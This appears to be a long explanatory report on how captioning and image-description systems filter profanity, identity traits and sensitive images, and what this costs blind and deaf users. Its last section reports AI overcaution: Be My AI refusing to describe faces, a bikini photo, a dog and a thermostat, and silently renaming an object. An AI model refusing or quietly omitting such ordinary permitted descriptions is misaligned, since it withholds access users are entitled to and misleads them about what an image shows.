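DeepL masks offensive words with asterisks in transcripts and translated captions, but not in spoken audio, and neither users nor administrators can turn the masking off. The company warns that its software sometimes transcribes names and technical terms as offensive words, so asterisks don't prove that anyone said something rude. Readers have to remember this each time they see asterisks, and will probably suspect the speaker anyway.

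### Swear words that nobody said

The best evidence for filtering comes from children's videos. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, collected English-language videos from popular channels aimed at children. They obtained YouTube's automatic transcript of each video and made a second with Amazon's speech recogniser. They then searched both transcripts for words unsuitable for a child to read.

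The researchers started with a published lexicon of more than 1,300 offensive words and added 76 taboo words that a psychologist had recorded children using. Many of these words also have innocent meanings, so the researchers checked the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar films rated for general audiences in the US. They removed any word that appeared at least five times, such as "dog", "pig" or "stupid". They also removed words for nationalities and religions, which left 1,301 words on the list.

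That list still flags a lot of harmless speech. Ramesh and colleagues point out that "ho", a slang term for a prostitute, may be Santa Claus laughing. They therefore separately counted 16 words that are unambiguously inappropriate. The table gives their results for the five channels with the most videos, and the totals for all the channels they list.

| Channel | Videos | YouTube, any taboo word | YouTube, highly inappropriate | Amazon, any taboo word | Amazon, highly inappropriate |
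|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame Street | 2,405 | 432 | 2 | 763 | 122 |
| Ryan's World | 1,437 | 892 | 9 | 1,138 | 383 |
| SimpleCrafts | 736 | 257 | 1 | 333 | 16 |
| Moonbug Kids | 632 | 497 | 31 | 499 | 63 |
| Sesame Studios | 320 | 62 | 0 | 113 | 10 |
| All listed channels | 7,013 | 2,768 | 57 | 3,672 | 813 |

The paper gives the number of videos as both 7,103 and 7,013. The channel figures add up to 7,013, so the larger number is almost certainly a mistake. The paper also refers to 24 channels but lists 23. It is unclear whether the "highly inappropriate" columns count transcripts or individual words. Either way, such words appeared in at most 0.8% of the YouTube transcripts and at most 11.6% of Amazon's. According to the paper, nearly one video in ten had at least one of these words in its YouTube or Amazon transcript.

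The choice of list therefore greatly changes the result. With the long list, 39% of YouTube's transcripts appear to have a problem, and with the short one, fewer than 1% do. Most of the difference is probably harmless words that people really said, which a filter using the long list would have masked. More than half of YouTube's 57 cases come from a single channel, Moonbug Kids.

YouTube's low figure may understate its recogniser's errors, because the mask had been on by default since 2020 and could have hidden some of the worst words before Ramesh and colleagues collected the transcripts. They don't discuss the mask. Amazon's column may be the better guide to what a speech recogniser of that period produced from children's videos without a mask.

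Two annotators listened to 100 randomly chosen passages whose transcripts contained "shit", "fuck", "crap", "rape" or "ass" to check whether anyone had said the word. Nobody had in any of the passages. In one, a child's toy crab had become "crap", and elsewhere a "beach towel" had become a "bitch towel". Likely causes included background music, songs, baby talk, children's voices and non-native English speakers.

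The study suggests that a confidence threshold, which would mask a swear word only when the system is unsure of it, would help little. Amazon's software gives each word a confidence score, and a great many of the taboo words scored high.

Ramesh and colleagues tried to repair the errors instead. They blanked out the taboo word, gathered alternatives with similar spellings or sounds, and used a language model to choose the one that best fitted the sentence. The best combination restored the right word in 28% of the YouTube cases and 25% of the Amazon cases. The models sometimes chose the rude word because they had also been trained mostly on writing for adults. Language models have improved greatly since 2022 and might do much better now. Unlike a mask, a successful repair gives the child back the word "crab".

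The study doesn't establish how many children saw these errors. The researchers didn't know how many watch with captions on, and YouTube's app for children had disabled most English subtitles, though the same videos had them on the main site. Similar errors have appeared outside children's videos and since 2022. A video editor reported in *Auto Transcript to Caption PP adding swear word* (2023) that Adobe's software had inserted a swear word nobody said. In *AI Closed Captioning*, adminhuuc (2024) described profanity "popping out of nowhere" in the Zoom captions that a church provided for its hard-of-hearing members. A Zoom employee recommended the profanity filter, which is reasonable advice for a church service. *Profanity filter*, by the live captioning company LiveVoice, gives an office example in which a badly pronounced "Google Sheet" is transcribed as "Google shit".

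### When a mask is right

Whether masking does more good than harm depends largely on how often people in the recording swear. Suppose an adult gives a talk that includes 20 swear words, and the recogniser transcribes all of them correctly but also mistranscribes five other words as swear words. The filter masks all 25. Twenty of those masks, or 80%, hide something the speaker said, and five prevent a false quotation.

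If the recogniser makes the same five mistakes in a children's video where nobody swears, every mask is right in the sense that it hides a word nobody said. The software and the list are the same in both cases. In general, if a recording has *r* real swear words and *m* other words misheard as swear words, the share of masks that hide a word someone said is *r* / (*r* + *m*).

Attributing an obscenity to someone who didn't say it may well do more harm than hiding one that they did say. If it is *c* times as harmful, masking in the adult talk prevents 5*c* units of harm and causes 20, so it is worthwhile only when *c* is greater than 4. A teacher falsely quoted as swearing at pupils might put *c* above 4, but five false obscenities hardly matter for a comedian who has already sworn 20 times. In the children's video, masking prevents more harm than it causes whatever the value of *c*.

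These numbers are invented, and the real ratio must vary widely between channels. YouTube could estimate it by having people listen to a sample of masked passages, much as Ramesh and colleagues did with their 100. Without such an estimate, the calculation supports masking by default on children's channels and leaving it off for most material aimed at adults. It doesn't justify denying viewers a switch, since an adult who knows that captions contain errors can decide which kind of error to accept.

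Even when the filter masks a word correctly, a child who reads "now we have a [ __ ] and it's green" still doesn't learn that the presenter said "crab", and an adult glancing at the screen may conclude that the presenter swore.

### Blocklists in training data

Developers also use word lists much earlier, to clean the text that language models learn from. These filters usually discard the whole document in which a listed word appears, so a bad match does far more damage.

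*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined blocklist filtering in C4, a collection of English web pages used to train models such as T5. C4's creators had removed every page that contained any entry on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude queries. It includes "sex", which also appears in medical advice and anti-discrimination law.

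The list cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million, or by about 8%. The removed pages held 21% of the text, so they were on average more than three times as long as the ones that remained. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word, so reports, court judgments and books are more likely to be removed than short advertisements.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. The rest of this small sample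 was the kind of material the filter was meant to remove.

Dodge and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each page was written in. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets and could misclassify ordinary web pages, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a nearly sevenfold gap is too large to dismiss. One reason may be that some listed words are reclaimed slurs, which the researchers note are less offensive when members of the group use them among themselves.

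A model that generates descriptions may cope less well with the speech and writing of people the text underrepresents if it is trained on such text. This would be a quality-of-service harm, meaning that a system works worse for one group of users than for others. Dodge and colleagues predicted this but didn't test for it, and their audit covers one collection from 2019. They recommended that developers stop using blocklists to build datasets from the web.

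Leaving the text unfiltered is also risky, especially for models that describe images. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M, a collection of about 414 million images paired with alt text from the web. They found pornography, rape imagery and racist slurs, and some innocent pictures had offensive alt text. A model trained on those pairs could learn to describe people in the same offensive terms, which would be under-censoring that could not be justified as an accurate description of the picture.

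The word search used by Birhane and colleagues is a poor measure of the problem. They looked for terms such as "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult" in the text or web address of each image-text pair. At least one term appeared in 34% of the 11,782 pairs that mentioned "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia. If the search matched letters inside longer words, "hot" would also have caught every "photo" and "hotel". The dataset's own AI-based flag marked only 164 of the pairs as unsafe. Birhane and colleagues distrusted the flag, and concluded that proper filtering must consider the image and text together and be much more sophisticated than string matching.

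Some developers have switched from lists of words to lists of websites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR, a collection that identifies adult pages using about 3.7 million web addresses from a list that schools use to control internet access. A hospital's page about sexual health can pass that filter however often it uses the word "sex". But the list also includes several social networks because some of their users post adult material, and a filter like this can also catch everyone else's posts.

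## Leaving out race, gender and other traits

Some filters leave out a trait, such as gender, rather than a particular word. The best-documented example is automatic alt text, which Facebook launched in 2016 for photographs posted without a description. Facebook decided that the feature would never call anyone a man or a woman.

### From 200 concepts to 97

Facebook's software searched each photograph for a fixed set of concepts and listed those it found, as in "Image may contain: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor". It listed people first, then objects, then the setting, according to the engineers' announcement, *Under the Hood*. The software could not list a concept outside the set, however obvious it was in the picture.

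Hanley and colleagues use Facebook's research paper, *Automatic Alt-text* (2017), to describe how the company chose the set. Thirty annotators reviewed a random sample of photographs and picked out three to ten prominent concepts in each. Facebook took the 200 most frequent concepts and deleted 103, leaving 97. It dropped "landmark" because an algorithm would have trouble learning it, and "young" and "happy" because they were vague and depended on context. It dropped "woman", "man", "girl" and "boy" on the grounds that gender is "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than a photograph can show.

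The deleted concepts had been candidates because annotators often thought them worth mentioning. "Beard" and "jewelry" stayed on the list, and both give readers clues to the deleted traits. "Baby" and "child" also stayed, although "young" was deleted, perhaps because people agree more on who is a baby than on where youth ends.

The remaining labels had to pass a confidence threshold of about 80%, or up to 98% for a few that Facebook considered sensitive. Facebook banned gender labels, but a company representative said publicly that the system might mention race if it was much more confident than usual. Hanley and colleagues studied Facebook's public statements and did not test the system, so their account doesn't show whether it ever named anyone's race.

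Facebook released a new version in January 2021 that used a model trained on billions of public Instagram pictures and their hashtags. Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) reports that the software could recognise more than 1,200 concepts, up from 100. Hanley and colleagues give the earlier number as 200, which seems to be the number of candidate concepts. Facebook had evaluated the concepts by gender, skin tone and age, and the software could now recognise weddings without white dresses. The company still left out any concept it could not identify reliably, and it announced no change to its rules on gender or race. In November 2021 it also stopped naming people, which it had done for those who opted in to face recognition.

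### Why Facebook preferred silence

Interviews with blind users persuaded Facebook's team that a wrong label could be worse than none. Schiller and Farivar (2017), in *Accessibility Research*, give the example of software that mistakes a small woman for a child. If a blind user knows that the friend who posted the picture has no children, the user might comment on the "child" and embarrass them both.

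Facebook's researchers cited a worse mistake as a reason to demand high confidence. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as "gorillas", repeating an old racist insult. This is a clear case of representational harm, which means harm done by portraying a group in a demeaning, stereotyped or erasing way. A blocklist of identity terms would not have prevented it, because "gorilla" is a valid label for the animal. Facebook's researchers recognised this difficulty and gave the milder example of tagging a person as a horse. Such a label becomes offensive only when the software applies it to a person, so a filter has to consider both the label and who or what it describes.

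Facebook considered letting the people who posted photographs check the descriptions first. It worried that blind users would feel indebted to their friends, and that the friends would do a lot of work on descriptions that perhaps nobody would hear. It also tried telling users how confident the software was. According to Schiller and Farivar, participants found this "ominous or robotic" and trusted the system less, so the team removed the confidence figures and relied on a high threshold instead. Users then couldn't tell when the software had left out a label because its confidence was below the threshold.

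Leaving out traits such as race and gender also had drawbacks for users, some of which Facebook measured. In a two-week field study, the company randomly assigned about 9,000 VoiceOver users to browse with or without the new descriptions. About 550 of the people who answered its survey said they were blind or visually impaired. Among respondents, 73% of those without the feature found recent photographs extremely hard to make out, compared with 42% of those with it. When Facebook asked for suggestions, 26% wanted more detail about the people in the pictures. Chancey Fleet, an accessibility advocate, has called the feature "famously useless in the blind community".

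### What a threshold implies about harm

Any confidence threshold contains a judgement about how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a correct label is worth *B*, a wrong one costs *C*, and saying nothing is worth zero. If the label has probability *p* of being right, the expected value of giving it is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). An 80% threshold is therefore right if *C* = 4*B*, meaning that a wrong label does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. A 98% threshold implies *C* = 49*B*.

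Those ratios assume that the threshold applies to the software's confidence about each photograph, as Hanley and colleagues report. Facebook's engineers instead wrote of a minimum "precision" of 0.8, rising to 0.99 for some concepts. Precision is the share of applied labels that are correct, so it is an average, and the software's confidence about some photographs will fall below it. If confidence is spread evenly between a cut-off and 100%, a precision of 80% corresponds to a cut-off of 60%, and *C* is only 1.5*B*. A precision of 98% corresponds to a cut-off of 96%, and *C* is 24*B*. Facebook may have been much less cautious than the first calculation suggests.

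The calculation also assumes that omitting the label does no harm, which the survey results contradict. If omitting it harms the reader by *S*, the system should give the label whenever *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* is greater than −*S*. The threshold for *p* then falls to (*C* − *S*) / (*B* + *C*).

| Cost of silence | Threshold when a wrong label costs 4*B* | Threshold when a wrong label costs 49*B* |
|---|---|---|
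| 0 | 80% | 98% |
| *B* | 60% | 96% |
| 2*B* | 40% | 94% |
| 4*B* | 0% | 90% |

For an ordinary label, counting even a modest harm from silence lowers the confidence threshold a lot, and if silence is as harmful as an error, the system should always guess. For a label like "gorilla" on a photograph of a person, the threshold hardly changes. Facebook's extra caution about sensitive labels therefore still makes sense, but its 80% threshold for everything else looks too high if blind users lose much from silence.

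Adding up the harms in this way hides who is harmed. A wrong label about race hurts both the person in the photograph and the reader it misleads, while leaving race out mostly hurts the reader. Two companies could agree on every probability and still choose different thresholds because they weigh the interests of the reader and the person in the photograph differently.

### What a threshold cannot settle

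The formula assumes that every label is either right or wrong and that the right ones are worth including. Hanley and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about technical accuracy, the only kind a confidence threshold addresses, from uncertainty about the nature of social categories and about relevance in context.

A model trained on annotators' labels estimates how likely an annotator would be to call someone a woman. A score of 98% does not mean there is a 98% chance that the person is a woman, because the annotators were also guessing from appearance. Raising the threshold to 99% would not fix this problem, which comes from the nature of the category.

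The formula cannot produce a total ban either. As long as *B* is positive and *C* is finite, the threshold stays below 100%, so a system that is confident enough should mention the trait. A ban on gender words needs another justification, such as the claim that a photograph cannot establish gender or that a correct label can still do harm. Facebook made the first claim. That is hard to reconcile with its apparent willingness to mention race at high confidence, since Hanley and colleagues point out that race is also a social category that visible features cannot settle.

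Relevance is a separate problem. Software can identify most wheelchairs accurately, and people broadly agree on what counts as one, but it can still be unclear whether to mention the friend's wheelchair in the holiday photograph. Facebook's method could not judge relevance for each picture, because it measured how prominent concepts were across a large sample and produced a single list for all photographs. Selecting concepts by frequency also disadvantages minorities. Wheelchairs appear in few random photographs, so they would probably miss the top 200 however much they mattered in the pictures that included them.

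### The museums' rules

Hanley and colleagues compare Facebook with Cooper Hewitt and the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago (MCA), where people write the descriptions.

| Trait | Facebook | Cooper Hewitt | MCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and skin tone | Race only at very high confidence; no public rule on skin tone | Skin tone when clearly visible; ethnicity when known and verified | Skin tone when clearly visible; race when obvious and known |
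| Gender | Never | When "clearly performed and/or verifiable" | When "clearly evident and verifiable" |
| Age | "Baby" and "child", but not "young" | Terms from "baby" to "older person" | Terms from "baby" to "older person" |
| Disability | No public rule | Visible physical disabilities | No rule |

Cooper Hewitt lets describers state a person's gender when it is clearly presented "and/or" confirmed, while the MCA requires both. If an old photograph shows an unknown person in a ball gown, a describer can write "woman" under Cooper Hewitt's rule but would write "person" under the MCA's. For skin tone, Cooper Hewitt recommends the names used for emoji, which run from light to dark. Its sample description of Michelle Obama's portrait names her and still mentions her skin tone, so that the name doesn't replace a description.

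Scale explains some of the differences between the MCA and Facebook. Users uploaded about 350 million images to Facebook each day, while the MCA's collection had about 2,500 pieces. A museum employee can look up a sitter's biography or contact the artist. But Hanley and colleagues don't think automation explains everything, because a careful person can still misdescribe someone and software can indicate uncertainty. Museums also expect to interpret what they display, whereas Facebook may prefer to appear neutral about what its users post.

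When identity is unknown, both museums describe visible features instead. One of Cooper Hewitt's examples describes two people of unknown gender, one wearing a halter top and looking over a bare shoulder, the other pushing back long hair. The description avoids the word "woman", but most readers will probably picture two women.

Hanley and colleagues question whether visible features can be separated neatly from social categories. In a society where nearly everyone has similar skin, people might have no reason to talk about skin tone. Describers notice it because society already sorts people by it. Details also change each other's meaning, so "long hair" suggests something different once the description adds "guitar".

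Another way to avoid guessing is to give the person's name and let readers rely on what they already know. This helps only if the reader knows the person or the person is famous. It can also pressure people to accept face recognition to avoid a bad description. Facebook has since abandoned face recognition, and today's models often avoid describing faces for related reasons.

### Being described, and wanting to know about others

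*It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) examines how the people most at risk of a wrong label feel about the trade-off. It draws on interviews with 25 screen reader users, who could speak as both readers and subjects of descriptions. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or people of colour, 11 were non-binary or transgender, and three belonged to both groups.

Nineteen participants knew that others had misrepresented their race or gender. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said this had affected them badly, compared with four of the 17 participants of colour. Sophie, who is Indian, said that blind acquaintances often took her for white because of how she spoke. Microsoft's Seeing AI app made similar mistakes from photographs. It sometimes described Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. Some participants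 played with the app at gatherings and laughed at its guesses, but others found it painful when it misgendered them.

Participants wanted to know much more about other people's appearance than they revealed about their own. Of the 21 who regularly described the photographs they posted, only three often mentioned their race, gender and disabilities, mainly because most assumed their friends already knew. Seventeen did mention canes, guide dogs and other access technology. Sixteen participants thought they would describe their appearance if they spoke publicly about race, gender or disability.

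As readers, 19 participants wanted this information when a conversation was about identity, even implicitly, as in discussions of housing or encounters with the police. Ten wanted it when looking for a particular perspective, such as a book by an author from a certain background. About half wanted to know who appeared in the media, and about half who they were talking to. Sophie learned only later that a colleague who had complained about her pay was Black, and said they might have discussed such things earlier if she had known.

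The same information can change how a reader understands a word. Jay came across a term that members of one group use among themselves, and he didn't know whether the poster belonged to that group. A sighted friend was able to tell him. Without that help, Jay said, he would probably have challenged the poster. A word filter would have hidden the term from Jay. A trait filter would have let him read it without telling him whether the poster belonged to the group, which he needed to know to understand it.

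These interviews also suggest that leaving traits out can do more harm than Facebook's survey implied. Some participants described themselves to audiences partly because they believed people assume everyone is white, cisgender and non-disabled unless told otherwise. If they are right, describing someone only as a "person" often leaves a wrong guess in place. In the formula, *S* should then include the chance that the reader's assumption is wrong multiplied by the harm of the mistake. This expected harm will be highest for people who differ from the assumed default, who are often the people that software mislabels.

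Bennett and colleagues discussed that second risk with participants, using the example of the Gender Shades project, which found that algorithms misclassified darker-skinned women more often than lighter-skinned men. A single confidence threshold can't correct for this. If the software's confidence scores are appropriately lower for darker-skinned women, it will describe them less often, and if the scores are too high, it will describe them wrongly more often.

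### Appearance or identity

Participants agreed most about wording. They wanted describers to ask people how they describe themselves, or to check a public profile. When neither was possible, 24 of the 25 preferred concrete details such as skin tone, hair, clothes and a cane over labels for race, gender or disability. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a photograph that might be described as showing "a Black, disabled, non-binary person" if that is how the person identifies, "a person with darker skin" if the describer doesn't know, or "Leila" for friends.

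Several participants still had doubts about descriptions based on appearance. Hoang asked what "medium skin tone" would mean to someone who has never perceived colour. Some worried that ranking people from light to dark encourages colourism, which is prejudice against darker skin within or between groups. Two thought sighted describers should share any assumptions they make about someone's identity instead of hiding them behind a list of features. Some transgender participants wanted descriptions to state their gender, because hearing it stated correctly was affirming.

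Most participants were excited that AI might tell them more about people's appearance, and Parker favoured "something rather than nothing". But they disagreed about whether that access was worth the risk of misrepresentation. Six wanted companies to offer such descriptions and improve them over time. Nine thought the risk was too high for now but hoped for a later release. Ten doubted that AI was suited to the task. Twenty-four wanted people to control how AI described them and to be able to opt out. Bennett and colleagues favoured caution and recommended using AI to help human describers. They had recruited participants through leaders of activist groups, so blind people in general may not share the participants' nearly unanimous views on wording. The disagreement over AI is more informative because even people who had thought a lot about both access and prejudice were divided.

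More recently, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) tested whether appearance-based wording is neutral. For *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, they collected 316 phrases, such as "a chiseled jawline", from language models, novels and people who had looked at photographs. They asked 304 US participants how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each feature. Each participant rated a given phrase for only one of the three. Participants associated 53% of the phrases significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others.

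This finding means that the appearance rule often fails to keep gender out of the reader's mind. But if the rule is meant to give blind readers the clues that sighted people have, a phrase that suggests gender is useful. Tracey, whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed, wanted "comparable information" for this reason. The rule works less well for non-binary people, whichever purpose it has. Raters agreed least about which features suggest a non-binary person, so a list of features will usually lead readers to picture a man or a woman. The participants judged each phrase by itself, though, and a full description might weaken or strengthen the association.

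### Current models

In 2020 Google changed its Cloud Vision service to label people "person" instead of "man" or "woman", because appearance doesn't reveal gender. In April 2021 Amazon's Rekognition still classified faces as male or female, while Microsoft's image description service mentioned gender only in some cases. Microsoft's *Alt text that informs* left open whether AI systems should supply sensitive demographic details.

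Those services produced labels that a developer could delete from a list. A vision-language model writes free text, which developers influence mainly through training and instructions, so it may tend to omit a trait without always doing so. Evidence about the current tools comes mostly from tests and from users, such as the iOS 27 beta tester whose niece and nephew were both described as "children".

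Be My AI has described these traits more readily. *Beyond Visual Perception* reports that it stated people's gender and estimated their age. It also told one participant that her friend was East Asian, which she was pleased to know. But it called a woman with short hair just "a person", and it labelled someone "an old woman" because of her grey hair. The participant who reported the second case would have preferred "a woman with grey hair". The seemingly cautious wording in the first case means that women who don't look conventionally feminine aren't described as women, while other women are.

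Follow-up questions can recover what a first description leaves out, but the answer may be a guess. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on more than 800 generated pictures of workers in 15 occupations. The workers' gender was impossible to see. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always wrote "the person". The fourth, LLaVA, often described the worker as male, including for 80% of the delivery drivers.

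The models then had to guess male or female in one word. All four called every firefighter male. They also called 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although women make up 92% of US hairdressers. Makeup artists were the only workers all four models usually called female.

A blind user who hears "the person" and asks "Is it a man or a woman?" is asking nearly the same question. If the picture is ambiguous, answering "male" would give the user a certainty that sighted viewers don't have. However, the prompt required a one-word answer, and a better system could say that the picture doesn't show the person's gender. The models were also fairly small and are no longer the latest, so current products may do better. When gender was clearly visible, the models reported it accurately.

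Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared the models' internal representation of each part of a picture with words such as "father" and "mother". For some occupations, including babysitters, the representation was closer to the female words, while the models' one-word answer was usually male. The female association was strongest in the middle layers and faded before the output. A model that uses neutral wording may therefore still have formed an association with gender, which a user's next question may bring out.

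Training models to be cautious can also make them withhold more about some groups than others. Wan and colleagues tested 16 language models and found that Gemini 3 Flash and several open models avoided answering much more often about non-binary people than about women or men. The tests used written phrases, not photographs. If models do the same when describing images, developers' caution will leave readers with less information about non-binary people.

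Models can also add unsupported details about disability. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models (2026)* includes an example in which a model described a woman in a flight attendant's uniform beside a private jet. The model interpreted her upright posture as a way of coping with poor eyesight, though nothing in the picture suggested any impairment. One example can't establish how often this happens, but a strict rule against inferring disability would help in this case. A rule against mentioning disability would go too far, because it would also remove visible wheelchairs from descriptions.

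### Four descriptions of one protester

Suppose the woman at the bus protest has dark brown skin and short grey hair, and she told the newspaper's reporter that she is a Black woman. The rules would produce roughly these descriptions of her.

| Rule | What a blind reader might hear |
|---|---|
| Facebook's 97 concepts | "Image may contain: 12 people, outdoor, text" |
| MCA | An older Black woman holds up a handwritten sign |
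| Cooper Hewitt | An older Black woman with short grey hair, in a wheelchair, holds up a sign, followed by its full wording |
| Bennett and colleagues' participants | The words she uses for herself or, if nobody can ask her, her skin tone, hair, clothes and wheelchair |

Facebook's line leaves out almost everything that made the newspaper choose the photograph. The MCA's rules allow a describer to mention the wheelchair but don't require it, and without that detail a reader may not realise that the insult on the sign was aimed at the woman. Cooper Hewitt's version is the best of the first three for this picture. The newspaper can improve on it by using the woman's own description of herself, since its reporter has spoken to her.

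An app on the reader's phone can't ask the woman anything. It should describe her wheelchair, which is easy to recognise and central to the story. It should also mention her skin tone, because most of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted to know this in settings like a protest about discrimination. If the light is poor and the app has only 75% confidence that her skin is dark, a threshold of 80% would make it leave this out. But if many readers would then assume that she is white, and that mistake does as much harm as a correct description does good, the threshold falls to 60% and the app should mention her skin tone, preferably with a "possibly". It has no comparable basis for naming her ethnicity.

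The people behind her need less description. Nobody has interviewed them, so their race and gender would be guesses, and listing a dozen guesses would distract from the sign. The number of people and anything striking about the group would be enough, with more detail on request.

Someone in the crowd might deserve a fuller description, such as a man holding a sign that reads "Cripples ride too". If he uses a wheelchair, he is probably reclaiming the word, as some disabled people do, but if he is standing at the edge and jeering, he may be mocking the protesters. A sighted reader can see the difference, but a blind reader can't tell if the app only reads out the sign.

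## When a model refuses to describe an image

An app might also refuse to read out the man's sign, or to describe the photograph at all, because of the slur. Users can't predict such a refusal the way they might learn to predict the effects of a word list or a ban on gender labels, because it depends on how the model classifies a whole picture or question. How much harm it does depends partly on whether users learn that something is missing.

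### Open refusals, partial descriptions and silent omissions

In an open refusal, the app replies, "I can't describe this image." The reader learns nothing about the protest but knows to try another app, a friend or a volunteer. A partial description with a notice might be "A woman in a wheelchair holds up a sign. I've left out its wording, which contains a slur." The reader then knows most of what the image shows and can ask someone what the sign says. A silent omission might be "A woman in a wheelchair outside city hall, with a crowd behind her." This sounds complete, so the reader has no reason to ask about a sign.

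In a discussion among Be My AI users on AppleVis' podcast page *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a blind traveller described photographing the thermostat in a freezing hotel room and asking how to make it warmer. The app replied that a safety constraint prevented it from telling him. The refusal at least led him to call a volunteer, and he learned that the thermostat had up and down buttons he could have found by touch. He was more puzzled that the app's first description hadn't mentioned the buttons.

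Be My AI's chat has a button for calling a sighted volunteer, so an open refusal is less of a problem there than in an app without one. But people don't want to show every picture to a stranger. A member of the AppleVis editorial team preferred to ask an AI tool about an adult image, because looking at it with a volunteer could be traumatic. Another user thought that making such a request would quickly get someone banned.

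A refusal that gives a misleading reason can also lead people to try the wrong fix. In September 2023, Be My AI responded to some ordinary photographs by describing a placeholder that read "This image was blocked because it may contain sensitive content". The pictures included a graduation ceremony and a birthday card from a user's grandmother. The model had apparently received the placeholder instead of the photograph and described it accurately. According to AppleVis, the owner of the graduation picture suspected a new iOS 17 feature and checked his phone's settings, which were unrelated to the problem.

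### The dispute over faces in Be My AI

Those blocked photographs were part of a dispute about faces that had begun months earlier. Be My Eyes had built Be My AI on OpenAI's GPT-4 and given some blind people early access, including Jonathan Mosen, who ran an employment agency in New Zealand. The app at first gave him information about people's faces, then stopped and told him the faces had been obscured for privacy reasons. He felt he should have the same information as a sighted person.

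OpenAI didn't want to release a face recognition tool, according to *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a New York Times report syndicated in Deccan Herald in July 2023. Its model could already name some public figures, and it might give a wrong name to someone who was nearly famous. Illinois and European countries require companies to get consent before using people's biometric information, such as a faceprint. OpenAI also worried that the model would comment on people's gender or emotional state.

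As with the woman at the protest, the equal-access standard doesn't require a model to name strangers. But sighted people can see a stranger's smile and form impressions of the person's mood and gender. A model can describe the smile without naming the person.

The app began describing faces again in early September, and by 8 September users on AppleVis were discussing the change. A few days later it stopped, and this time it wouldn't describe the rest of the picture either. David Redmond, writing for the Irish charity Vision Ireland, said that he and his colleagues found the app now blocked any image with a face. Some parents had just used it to hear descriptions of their children for the first time, and Redmond described the arguments in Facebook groups as at boiling point.

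Be My Eyes responded on 18 September with *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). The company called the privacy considerations legitimate but shared its users' frustration. It stressed that they were asking for basic descriptions of faces, not identification. Without such descriptions, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. The company warned that the app might refuse some images altogether while it worked on the problem with OpenAI.

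The next morning, Be My Eyes updated its privacy policy, and the app was soon describing faces again. Redmond asked the company's chief executive what had happened, but he only confirmed that the feature was working and referred Redmond back to the statement. Users had lost and regained the descriptions twice without a clear explanation of what had changed.

Redmond took the privacy concerns seriously, partly because the app had once told him someone's name without being asked. He compared the problem to a taxi driver not wanting a guide dog in the car. Society has decided that the blind passenger's rights come first in that case, but it hasn't decided whether blind people's rights also outweigh the objections of people who don't want AI to analyse their faces.

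Using Be My Eyes leaves a record, unlike relying on a guide dog or a sighted person's glance. The app sends each photograph to OpenAI and by default keeps it for 30 days. This is a good reason to store less data, but a weaker reason to withhold the description, because by then the user has already uploaded the photograph.

Be My AI now describes faces but doesn't identify people or give detailed information about them, according to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*. As of August 2026, users in Illinois still got no descriptions of faces. The company believes its descriptions comply with the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act but is being cautious because lawsuits under the act have cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars. It calls this 2008 law 15 years old, so it may not have revised its explanation since 2023.

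The courts have since become somewhat friendlier to companies. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) discusses a case in which a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against Meta under the Illinois act because the face scan could not identify the man who sued. That reasoning seems to favour an app that describes faces without identifying anyone. However, courts in Illinois don't have to follow the ruling, which came from the Ninth Circuit, covering western states, and a blind person in Chicago still gets a less detailed description of a family photograph than a blind person in New York.

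### Nudity, medical images and violence

Be My AI still refused other requests after it resumed describing faces. One AppleVis user had asked it for a closer description of a photograph of his wife in a bikini. The app refused without asking whether she objected, saying that it was a respectful AI and wanted to protect the privacy of people in photographs. His wife, who was listening, laughed and asked why she would have posed for a photograph in a bikini on a beach if she had wanted privacy.

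The same man said the app refused to describe a photograph of his dog, citing community guidelines, and then described another taken from the same position. A different user reported that the app called a glass sex toy a "glass ornament" and wouldn't describe its shape. If the model had recognised the object, this was a silent and misleading omission. Lane (2023), an early tester of the app, wrote on 1 October in *Exciting news! Be My Eyes is going live with Be My AI* that everyone involved wanted to solve the problem of sensitive material but that it would take time. These individual accounts illustrate the kinds of refusal that users met, but not how often they occurred.

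Google's Chrome browser can describe images that lack alt text. Google's *Get image descriptions on Chrome* tells users that their screen reader will say "No description available" if it can't describe an image. Google's *More accessible web images arrive in 10 new languages* says the system is unlikely to describe sketches, cartoons, memes or screenshots. Google also evaluates images and their descriptions for fairness, safety and quality before showing a description. A user who hears the message can't tell whether the image is a cartoon or has failed a safety check.

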